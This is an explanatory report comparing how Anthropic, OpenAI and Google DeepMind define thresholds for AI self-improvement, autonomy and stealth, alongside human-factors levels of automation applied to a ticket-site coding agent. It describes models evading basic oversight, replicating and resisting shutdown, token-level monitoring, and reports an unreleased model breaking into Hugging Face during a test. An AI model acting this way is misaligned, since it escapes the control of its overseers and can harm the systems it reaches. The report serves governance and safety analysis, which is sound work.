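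The company must observe or expect this doubling relative to both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must plausibly lead to even greater acceleration. A lab that doubled its pace just by buying more computers wouldn't cross the threshold.

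The July 2026 revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down. Suppose progress without AI tools fell from ninefold to threefold a year, and the tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the pace, since ninefold progress is two threefold gains in a row, but overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue at a steady pace. It wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up further improvements to AI, and acknowledges that this has been hard to define. A lab could therefore come to depend on AI for much of its progress without meeting the second test.

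Anthropic's own plans for this threshold include unusually ambitious security research, and records of all critical AI development that AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and publish Risk Reports with outside review. It goes further in its recommendations for the industry, which are that developers should be able to show that even state-backed attackers and their own most privileged employees, including the chief executive, couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about level 4 on a five-level scale of how strong an attacker a lab could resist, developed by the American research organisation RAND.

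### OpenAI's single scale and how it split

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) put self-replication and AI research on one scale, called model autonomy, with four grades. A model graded low could take individual steps but couldn't plan and carry out an open-ended task. A medium model could do this in a test environment, with instructions and help. A high model could deal with unexpected problems in the real world without correction, or do new machine learning work that was a significant step towards improving itself. A model was critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild, escape from OpenAI's security, or do AI research entirely on its own.

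The word "or" made the grades hard to interpret, because a model could be rated critical for being a superb researcher even if it could not survive outside the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) therefore split model autonomy into three "distinct aspects": AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI also dropped the low and medium grades from the whole framework because they had played no part in its operation.

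OpenAI made only self-improvement a "tracked category", with its own thresholds and safeguards. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI made the other two "research categories" because it didn't yet understand well enough how they would lead to severe harm.

A model reaches the high threshold for self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The threshold doesn't depend on how much authority the assistant has. An assistant that suggests experiments for the researcher to run could provide the same benefit as one that runs them without asking. The threshold itself triggers only one safeguard, tighter security. OpenAI treats reaching it as a sign that self-improvement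 may be starting to speed up, and that the company should by then have made significant progress on its larger investments in safety and security.

The critical threshold is for recursive self-improvement, or fully automated AI research. OpenAI gives two indicators, either of which is enough:

- The leading indicator is an agent that is better than human research scientists.
- The lagging indicator is a model that cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

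OpenAI gives the improvement from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and suggests that a sped-up generation might take four weeks. The leading indicator is based on the model's capability, while the lagging indicator is based on results. If a model reaches the critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

OpenAI's lagging indicator requires progress at five times the normal pace, which is much faster than the doubling in Anthropic's policy. With Anthropic's illustrative figures, a full year at five times the normal pace would mean a scale-up of 9 to the power of 5, or about 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold at double the pace. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently and OpenAI requires only several months at the faster pace. But a lab could clearly reach Anthropic's threshold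 long before it met OpenAI's indicator.

### Working without direction in OpenAI's framework

Long-range autonomy comes closest to the everyday idea of an AI system acting on its own. OpenAI defines it as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to cause the kind of harm covered by a high threshold, such as a cyberattack. The actions may include tricking people when necessary. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and break the law in ways that together cause severe harm. The definition applies whether someone instructs the model to do this or it starts on its own.

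Both definitions are based on capability. OpenAI plans to respond to autonomous replication by making it a tracked category. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is also at a high or critical level in a tracked category.

The cybersecurity thresholds also refer to autonomy. A model can reach the critical level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal. A person would set the goal, and the model could do all the proposing, choosing and acting. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first critical rating for cybersecurity, for the company's Astra model.

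OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of a model rated high for cybersecurity. The framework connects this risk with long-range autonomy, but its wording was unclear enough that people later disputed whether GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, needed the safeguards. A high rating for self-improvement doesn't by itself require them, even though a model with that rating would be doing a lab's research.

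OpenAI describes several arguments it could use to show that a misaligned model wouldn't cause severe harm. One is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. Others rest on the model's values, its obedience to instructions, oversight by people and other AI systems, or limits on its access to the internet and to passwords. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the post criticised the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying a level of assurance, which made the framework less of a commitment.

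### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had concluded that the document, most of which dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. It made the decision because Astra appeared to be close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity and because an unreleased model had, during a test, broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

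OpenAI also introduced monitoring that checks every token, or small piece of text, that a model processes. It is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and requires about 20 per cent extra computing. Constantin reports that no such monitoring was running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Any safeguard that depends on first recognising a capability can fail in this way.

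The replacement doesn't appear to have come out by early December 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a lab continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI was still working on a framework to formalize these practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and public release.

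OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It didn't replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Google DeepMind's stealth and research levels

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had an autonomy level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The current version, 3.1, published on 17 April as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), no longer has this level. It instead has one level for stealth and situational awareness and two for machine learning research.

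A model reaches the stealth level if it can discover and use relevant details of its surroundings, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The term "situational awareness" is easily confused with "situation awareness" in human factors research, which refers to the operator's awareness. Google is concerned about the machine understanding too much about its operators.

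The stealth level is defined by capability, although what counts as getting around "basic oversight" depends partly on the oversight in place. It is a "tracked capability level", a category Google introduced in version 3.1 for significant but less than severe risks. When a model reaches this level, Google regularly assesses the risk from misalignment, including when staff use the model for high-risk work inside the company. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Google can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.

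The two research levels are "critical capability levels", for severe risks. The acceleration level applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", making AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Although the category is named for capability, this threshold depends on how the model has been used. If two models had identical abilities but Google had used only one of them in this way, only that one would reach the acceleration level.

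If a threshold depends on results that have already occurred, safeguards could come too late. Google tries to avoid this by setting alert thresholds, which should indicate that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It may also use records of how much its own research has sped up. Google gives a sensible reason for trusting these records for AI research but not for weapons. Outsiders might try much harder than Google to get help with weapons from a model, but Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does.

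For the acceleration level, Google recommends security in line with level 3 on RAND's scale. It expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' workflows, so someone who stole just a model would get only part of the benefit.

The automation level is again defined by capability. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI, at approximately comparable cost. A model that could do the work for four times the cost of the staff would meet the cost condition in Anthropic's policy but probably not the one in Google's. Google recommends level 4 security for models at the automation level, though it emphasises that the whole field would have to adopt that level of security.

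Google has to complete a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model at either research level or uses one internally for high-risk work. Further development requires only adequate security. OpenAI, by contrast, has to halt development of a model at its critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards.

### How firmly the thresholds bind the labs

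All three labs let their competitors' actions affect their safeguards. Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models, if necessary, when it has clear evidence of a significant lead or strong evidence that its competitors can contain catastrophic risks. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the other developer. Google may accept security that matches what other companies apply to similar models.

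The final decisions also rest largely with the companies' own leaders. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides. The board can reverse that decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Reports. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Google leaves its decisions to an unnamed "governance function".

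### Sorting the thresholds

The table groups the current thresholds by what they are based on. If a threshold can be crossed in two ways, the table lists each way separately. It leaves out thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

| Threshold | Capability | Access | Use or results | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: high-stakes settings | Moderate autonomy and subterfuge | Extensive, to sensitive assets | Heavy reliance | Disclosure and analysis in Risk Reports |
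| Anthropic: automated research, by replacement | Could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | Not considered | Not required | Security projects, full records, alignment tests and outside review |
| Anthropic: automated research, by acceleration | Not tested directly | Not considered | Pace doubles, or Anthropic expects it to | Same as for replacement |
| OpenAI: high self-improvement | As useful as a good assistant for every researcher | Not considered | Judged by equivalent impact | High security controls |
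| OpenAI: critical self-improvement, leading indicator | Better than human research scientists | Not considered | Not required | Halt development until safeguards exist |
| OpenAI: critical self-improvement, lagging indicator | Not tested directly | Not considered | New generation in a fifth of the time | Halt development until safeguards exist |
| OpenAI: long-range autonomy | Long harmful tasks without direction | Not considered | Not required | Misalignment report, if another rating is high or critical |
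| OpenAI: autonomous replication | Survives, spreads and causes severe harm | Not considered | Not required | Becomes a tracked category |
| Google: stealth | Could evade basic oversight | Not considered separately | Not required | Regular risk assessments, and monitoring if necessary |
| Google: research acceleration | Not tested directly | Not considered | Has substantially sped up AI progress | Level 3 security and a safety case |
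| Google: research automation | Could do any AI research team's work at similar cost | Not considered | Not required | Level 4 security and a safety case |

These thresholds can't all be ranked on a single scale. A brilliant research model kept in a sealed test environment could meet Anthropic's test for replacing researchers without coming near the company's high-stakes threshold. A mediocre model that maintains the lab's training systems and holds the passwords could meet the high-stakes threshold without coming near the research one, so neither model ranks above the other. OpenAI's two levels of self-improvement do run in order, and Google describes its three levels as tiers. But Google's lowest tier concerns evading oversight and the upper two concern research, so a model could reach an upper tier without meeting the lowest.

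Crossing a research threshold also does not mean that people have given up control. A lab could double its pace of progress while a person still approved every experiment, which would be level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A less useful model might run its experiments without permission, at level 7, and cross no threshold.

Apart from Anthropic's high-stakes threshold and its rule about fully autonomous research, these frameworks address authority mainly through safeguards. Anthropic suggests reviewing code and restricting what models can access, while Google mentions limiting their "affordances", or the means they have to act. OpenAI's examples include making a model wait for human approval, withholding passwords, and recording its actions for later review. OpenAI's measures leave people with very different amounts of control, and it doesn't specify which of them a model at a given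 threshold must have.

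## One coding agent classified under each scheme

A theatre ticket company's website has started charging some customers twice. In a single instruction, an engineer tells a general-purpose agent to find the fault, fix it and release the fix. The agent reads the site's logs and code, reproduces the double charge on a test copy of the site, works out the cause, edits the code, runs the tests and puts the new version on the live site. This takes about 200 commands, such as opening a file or searching a log.

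The company could set up the scaffold in any of these ways without changing the model or its tools:

- Every command: the agent shows the engineer each command and waits for a yes before running it.
- Release only: the agent runs its commands freely, but the engineer has to approve the finished fix before it goes live.
- No approval: the agent does everything, including the release, and then sends the engineer a report.

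In all of them the engineer can press a stop button.

### The setups on the human factors scales

Sheridan and Verplank's scale ranks single decisions, so choosing which command to run next and deciding whether to release the fix each get their own level. If the engineer approves every command, both decisions are at level 5, where the computer selects an action and carries it out only with approval. If the engineer approves only the release, the release is at level 5 and the commands are at level 7, where the computer acts and tells the person afterwards. If no approval is required, both are at level 7.

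In the release-only setup, human approval protects customers only from a bad release. If the agent mistakenly tried to reproduce the fault on the live payment system, it could charge real people before the engineer saw anything. A manager who wanted one number for this setup might choose 5 because a person approves the release, but that number would not reflect this risk.

Small details of the scaffold also change the level. If the agent left its report in a log for the engineer to look up, its unapproved decisions would be at level 8. If the release went ahead unless the engineer objected within an hour, it would be at level 6. AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for building agents, has a setting that makes an agent ask for human input after every step. But *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent with this setting may carry on after a delay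 if its developer has also given it an automatic reply. The company might then think its agent was at level 5, though it would be closer to level 6 whenever the engineer was away.

*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) matches its own five levels to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Its "delegated executor", which corresponds to level 5 or 6 on that scale, carries out tasks but has no authority to break them into smaller ones. Its "proactive actor", which corresponds to level 6 or 7, can also divide up the work and start subtasks. The agent that asks before every command fits neither description well, since it plans the whole repair but can't open a file without permission. The metamodel usefully treats planning and acting as separate kinds of authority, but its levels assume that an agent gains the authority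 to act first.

Approvals affect some of the four stages of automation but not others. When the engineer approves every command, the agent needs permission to gather information and to act on its choices, so those two stages are at a medium level. Analysis is highly automated in every setup, because the agent can work out the cause of the fault without running a command that needs approval. Carrying out the action is also highly automated, since the agent does the typing even when the engineer makes the decision. Removing approvals raises some stages and lowers none, so the setups can be ranked without a rule for weighing one stage against another.

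SAE's levels apply only to vehicles, but they can be applied to the coding agent by analogy. The long run of commands corresponds to driving, checking the agent's work to watching the road, and the company's own software to the operational design domain. Approving every command is closest to level 2, because the engineer has to pay attention throughout. The match is loose, since a level 2 driver corrects the car after it moves, while the engineer approves each command before it runs. The release-only setup resembles level 3, in which the system works unwatched until it alerts a person, who must be ready to take over.

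When no one has to approve the fix, the SAE level depends on what happens if the fix goes wrong. If an on-call engineer has to repair the site, the setup is still level 3. If the agent detects the errors and restores the old version itself, much as a car might pull over and stop, the setup is level 4. So the company could remove the last approval without changing the SAE level, and then raise the level by adding an undo function.

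### The same agent against the labs' thresholds

If the lab that made the model has tested it and found it well short of doing a research team's work, the ticket company's approvals do not change that result. Anthropic's test of replacing its research staff, OpenAI's comparison with human research scientists and Google's test of automating a team's work all concern what the model could do. So do OpenAI's definitions of long-range autonomy and self-replication. A model that could run a long cyberattack alone has that ability even while an engineer is approving each of its searches.

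Labs already treat one model in several configurations this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model with two sets of safeguards. Fable blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos permits. Anthropic ran its threshold evaluations on Mythos, the less restricted version, and judged the model's capability to be well below that of Anthropic's human researchers and engineers.

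A lab can still get a misleading result if it tests an agent that is waiting for an approval nobody is there to give. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that earns money entirely alone with one that fails alone but would succeed if a user approved one step with a click. A pass-or-fail test would make the second agent look safer, although the risks are similar.

Whether an agent meets Anthropic's high-stakes threshold depends on how much people rely on it and what it can access, as well as on its ability. The ticket company's agent falls short in every setup. But if Anthropic used the same agent for similar work on the software that trains its next model, the agent would get closer to the threshold with each approval Anthropic removed. It would also get closer if engineers stopped reading the code.

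Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses internal and external use separately and considers catastrophic harm less likely from external use than from internal use. It also lists reviews of proposed code changes among the measures that can block a model's actions, and the release-only setup provides roughly that kind of review. If Anthropic used such an agent for large-scale research with no approvals, the agent could also fall under the rule that Risk Reports must cover internal models doing fully autonomous research.

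The thresholds based on the pace of AI progress can't be applied to a single agent. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared its acceleration threshold met in an amended prospectus filed on 10 November 2026. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A document dated the day before gave Anthropic's judgement, which the company called uncertain, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because a company's progress can speed up even if no single model is responsible.

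### A stronger model with the same permissions

Suppose the ticket company keeps the release-only setup but replaces the model with one that could do all of an AI lab's research, better than the lab's scientists and at a similar cost. The new model crosses Anthropic's replacement threshold, OpenAI's leading indicator for critical self-improvement and Google's automation level. The ratings on the human factors scales stay the same. The agent still runs its commands at level 7 and waits for approval of the release at level 5, and the engineer has the same duties.

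OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are a similar case. OpenAI assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as high for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the critical threshold. That threshold concerns what a model can do, regardless of the approvals customers build into their own software.

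The table shows all four cases. "Below" means that the agent doesn't meet the threshold.

| Scheme | Every command | Release only | No approval | Stronger model, release only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank: running commands | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sheridan and Verplank: releasing the fix | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Stage 1: gathering information | Medium | High | High | High |
| Stage 2: analysing it | High | High | High | High |
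| Stage 3: choosing an action | Medium | High for commands, medium for the release | High | High for commands, medium for the release |
| Stage 4: carrying it out | High | High | High | High |
| SAE, by analogy | 2 | 3 | 3, or 4 if the agent can undo its own release | 3 |
| Anthropic: replacing research staff | Below | Below | Below | Crossed |
| Anthropic: high-stakes settings, at the ticket company | Below | Below | Below | Below |
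| Anthropic: high-stakes settings, inside an AI lab | Least likely to be met | More likely | Most likely for this model | More likely than with the weaker model |
| OpenAI: better than human research scientists | Below | Below | Below | Crossed |
| OpenAI: long-range autonomy and self-replication | Same result in every setup | Same | Same | Needs new tests |
| Google: stealth | Below | Below | Below | Needs new tests |
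| Google: automating a research team's work | Below | Below | Below | Crossed |
| All three labs: pace of AI progress | Does not apply to one agent | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The entries for the first model assume that its lab tests it with the best scaffold available. The stronger model needs new tests for stealth and self-replication because a model that is very good at research isn't necessarily good at evading oversight or keeping itself running outside the lab.

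### Schemes that record both ability and freedom

Neither kind of scheme captures both changes, so several researchers have tried to combine the two kinds. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covers artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the things people can. It grades performance against skilled adults. A "competent" system matches at least the median, and an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The paper separately records whether a system is narrow or general. A second scale grades autonomy by whether the AI serves as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent.

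Morris and colleagues link the two scales because they think better performance "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, though people can still choose a lower level. The ticket company's stronger model would correctly get a higher performance grade and keep the same autonomy level. The autonomy scale distinguishes less well between kinds of approval. Both setups that require approval fit "AI as an expert", in which the AI leads the work and the person gives guidance, even though the engineer approves 200 commands in one and a single release in the other.

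Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives feedback but may have no way to take direct control. An approver deals only with obstacles and consequential actions, and an observer can only watch or press an emergency off-switch. They disagree with Morris and colleagues about how autonomy relates to ability, arguing that powerful models make effective agents at every level, including the lowest.

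In the release-only setup, the engineer is clearly an approver (level 4). With no approval, the engineer is an observer (level 5), but only if they can't redirect the agent during the repair. Even a chat box would rule out level 5. The setup where the engineer approves every command is harder to classify. The approving role suggests level 4, but Feng and colleagues also describe an agent that must consult its user before each action as having low autonomy. At level 1, the agent likewise waits for approval before acting on its own suggestions, although the user does the long-term planning. Two careful people could therefore classify this setup as level 1 and level 4.

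Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and working environment, so the ticket company would have to renew it after switching to the stronger model, even if the approvals stayed the same. This is a practical way to connect an agent's ability with its authority while keeping the two distinct.

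Their proposed test, however, partly undoes the distinction. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The level at which it passes is the agent's level. This measures how much help the agent needs, whereas their definition of autonomy concerns how much the developer designed it to involve the user. A stronger model would need less help and so get a higher level, even if its permissions stayed the same.

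*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels into six levels of autonomy, from none to full. It adds separate scales for efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), the complexity of the agent's goals and the generality of its abilities. An agent therefore gets a rating on each scale, as it does for each of the four stages of automation. No longer requiring the engineer's approval would raise the agent's autonomy. Connecting it to the live payment system would raise its efficacy, and a stronger model might be able to handle more complex goals.

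Cihon and colleagues look for autonomy in an agent's code. They score five attributes as lower, middle or higher:

- the actions the agent can take;
- the environment it runs in, such as a sealed-off part of a computer;
- how freely it can continue or involve other agents;
- how often it consults a person;
- how easily people can see what it is doing.

Evaluators can read some of these scores directly from settings in the agent's code. In AutoGen, for example, a setting determines whether an agent asks for human input always, only at the end of a job, or never. Inspecting the code avoids the cost and danger of running the agent, and might let evaluators check thousands of open-source projects. If the ticket company went from approving every command to approving none, only the score for consulting a person would change, because the agent could already run any code and reach the live site.

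A code inspection can miss important things, though. If the ticket company's approval step is in its release system rather than the agent's code, someone inspecting the agent won't find it. An agent that talks to a person may also direct several other agents that never talk to one, as Cihon and colleagues found in two of the applications they inspected. The scores also leave out the model, so switching to a stronger one wouldn't change them.

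Tools for companies are starting to use these schemes. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) combine Feng and colleagues' levels with scores from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, access to systems and the sensitivity of data. A single 3 makes an agent high-risk. The ticket company's agent would score 1 for autonomy if it needed approval for every command. But if its access to customers' payment details scored 3, it would be high-risk in every setup. This is a cautious way to decide how closely to govern an agent, but the final rating wouldn't show whether anyone has to approve its actions.

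### Whether raters agree

Cihon and colleagues tested whether three researchers would give the same scores to ten applications built with AutoGen. The researchers' overall agreement was 0.64, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, but it varied widely between attributes.

The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how often two raters gave the same score. It assumes that the individual scores were distributed in the same way as the final scores the researchers agreed on.

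| Attribute | Kappa | Applications scored lower, middle and higher | Estimated raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How freely agents continue or involve others | 0.67 | 2, 5, 3 | 80% |
| Consulting a person | 0.65 | 2, 1, 7 | 84% |
| Environment | 0.60 | 1, 2, 7 | 82% |
| Visibility to people | 0.47 | 5, 5, 0 | 74% |
| Actions | 0.30 | 0, 2, 8 | 78% |

The low kappa for actions probably overstates the raters' disagreement, because eight of the ten applications received the same score, which made chance agreement high. Still, an agent's possible actions were hard to list because developers can add tools that aren't part of AutoGen. Raters also struggled to decide whether a log that helps developers makes an agent visible to its users.

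The attribute closest to authority, consulting a person, did comparatively well. But the scores are coarse, and Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that approvals are hard to rank. It isn't obvious whether an agent that asks only after trying several ways to find information is more autonomous than one that asks after each mouse click. With ten applications, changing a few scores could also alter the results considerably.

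The other three joining schemes rest on worked examples and proposals, which show how to apply the levels but not whether different people would apply them the same way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret their framework's scores differently. For example, in a table of coding assistants, they predict that a simple autocomplete tool will be low-risk, but their full scoring makes it medium-risk.

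Applying the labs' thresholds can also require subjective judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. According to the forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks but not for self-improvement, so there was no second rating to compare with OpenAI's own.

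## Arguments for and against ranking autonomy by level

Some researchers object to ranking autonomy at all. Most of their arguments are older than the labs' thresholds and concern levels of automation. The arguments are about what a level can express, so they would still apply if clearer definitions helped raters agree.

### How automation changes the work

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that deciding "who does what" can't improve coordination, because automation transforms human work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They reject the idea of automation as substitution, which Fitts's list encourages, in which a machine takes over one part of a job and the rest stays the same. They think designers should ask how to make people and machines get along.

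An engineer at the theatre ticket company who fixes payment faults by hand also learns how the payment system works. If the agent wrote the fixes, the engineer would have to judge unfamiliar code, decide how far to trust the agent's tests and notice when a confident report is wrong. Sheridan and Verplank's scale would show choosing and acting passing from the person to the computer, but it doesn't cover the new work of checking or the knowledge the engineer would no longer pick up.

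Parasuraman and colleagues planned for such changes by requiring designers who use their model to consider how each level will affect the operator. The objection is therefore stronger against a simple list of levels than against their model. But the model helps only if designers can predict these effects from the level, and researchers disagree about whether they can.

### The US military's experience with levels

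The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense abandon "levels of autonomy". A task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and concluded that they didn't help designers much. The levels drew attention to the computer rather than to how it works with its operator. They also implied that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. In practice, software might hold an unmanned aircraft on course while a person decides where to point its camera, and the division of work might change again for landing.

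The armed services had also turned levels into development plans, with milestones based on what the computer could do. A manager who wants to reach the next level may add functions whether or not the crew needs them. The board blamed this approach for brittle designs, which cope badly with unexpected conditions and need extra staff to compensate. It reported that 170 people might support a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft. But that figure is weak evidence against levels, because the board linked it to rising demand. Planners had expected about 20 patrols, but commanders came to want 85 around the clock.

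Much of this criticism concerns misuse. The board noted that people often misread Sheridan and Verplank's levels as steps of increasing difficulty, when their purpose was to describe how a person and a machine were working together at a given moment. The levels apply to single decisions, so an aircraft can be at two levels at once. Still, anyone who publishes a list numbered from 1 to 10 should expect some readers to treat the higher levels as goals.

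The board proposed examining each design from several viewpoints instead of using levels. Designers would consider everyone from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, how work shifts between phases of a mission, and trade-offs such as performing best in expected conditions versus coping with surprises. The board called this a candidate framework and hadn't shown that it led to better designs. Regulators would also find it harder to use than levels, because a rule can cover all cars at level 3 but can't easily be based on a discussion of trade-offs.

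Levels have proved less precise than regulators need. Porter and colleagues quote a British minister who told Parliament that the SAE levels were not precise enough for technical standards. The car industry has invented "level 2+" and "level 2++" to get around uncertainty about level 3. The same number can also mean different things in different industries. A person serves as the fallback in a level 3 car, but not on a level 3 ship under one maritime scheme.

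### Ability, freedom and dependence

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), supported the board's advice and added their own objections. They pointed out that in everyday use "autonomy" can mean either self-sufficiency (being able to take care of oneself) or self-directedness (freedom from outside control). These are close to capability and authority, and each combination of the two has its own problem.

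| | Little freedom | Much freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | People carry most of the burden | Over-trust: the machine acts beyond its abilities |
| High ability | Under-reliance: people don't use all that the machine can do | People may not understand what the machine is doing |

NASA's early Mars rovers were able to do more on their own than they were free to do. A large team of engineers directed them in detail because a mistake would have been so serious. Whether this was under-reliance or good sense depends on how serious a failure would be, which neither the ability dimension nor the freedom dimension measures.

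The fact that one scale can't show two dimensions is an argument for using two scales, as some of the joining schemes do. The problem in the bottom right of the table is harder for any ranking to deal with. Even a machine with both ability and freedom is hard to work with if people can't tell what it is doing, why, or when it will finish. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that members of a team, whether people or machines, must be able to observe, understand and predict one another.

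Suppose two coding agents both need approval before they release a fix. One shows the engineer the new code, the test results and the customers the fix might affect, while the other shows only a button marked "Proceed". Both are at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the engineer has much more control over the first.

In a 2018 paper, Matthew Johnson, who co-wrote the paper on myths, and other colleagues recommended a design method called co-active design. According to Kaber's *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), designers analyse how the person and the machine depend on each other and use this to decide what to automate. At the ticket company, they might find that the agent needs the engineer to explain which odd-looking charges are deliberate and that the engineer needs to know what the agent hasn't tested,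 neither of which a level would show.

But co-active design requires more information than assigning a level does. According to Kaber, designers have to know what each party can do and how the work will flow. A general-purpose agent has no planned flow of work until someone gives it a task, so a developer would have to repeat the analysis for each kind of job. The critics' agreement also counts for less than it would from separate groups, because Woods co-wrote both the 2002 paper and the one on myths, and Johnson worked on both the myths paper and co-active design.

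The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that more automation need not mean less human control. Gao and colleagues report that he considers a single scale from human control to automation oversimplified and potentially dangerous. He puts the two on separate axes, so a design can be high on both. A phone camera, for instance, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the subject and when to take the picture.

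Giving a machine more authority over any one decision, though, usually leaves the person with less. If a camera sets the exposure automatically, the photographer doesn't set it. A camera can combine high automation with high human control mainly because they apply to different decisions. Shneiderman's argument is a good reason not to assign one level to a whole product, but Sheridan and Verplank's scale can still describe each decision.

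### The 2018 exchange

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on these disagreements. David Kaber, who had devised a ten-level taxonomy with Endsley, wrote the opening article, and other researchers replied. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber acknowledged several criticisms, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for outcomes and don't address the right design question.

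Kaber wanted to repair the levels by adding detail, so that a designer could look up a level and see how it was likely to affect people's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal use and when something went wrong. He rewrote the SAE levels as an example. His level 3 gives the human a larger part in navigation and in monitoring the road and the system, whereas SAE's level 3 lets the user stop watching the road.

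In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argued for abandoning the whole approach. In years of realistic simulator studies of complex industrial processes, they had found human factors models of little use for predicting performance. They doubted that anyone would collect enough data to fill in Kaber's tables. The number of combinations supports their doubt. If each of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages can be at any of ten levels, there are 10,000 possible profiles, and each might affect a pilot differently from a nuclear operator.

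More data might not help if, as Jamieson and Skraaning suspect, the concepts themselves are faulty. Their reason is that the behaviour of a complex system emerges from how its parts interact and can't be worked out from a list of who does what. They also argued that most of the supporting experiments used students doing simple laboratory tasks.

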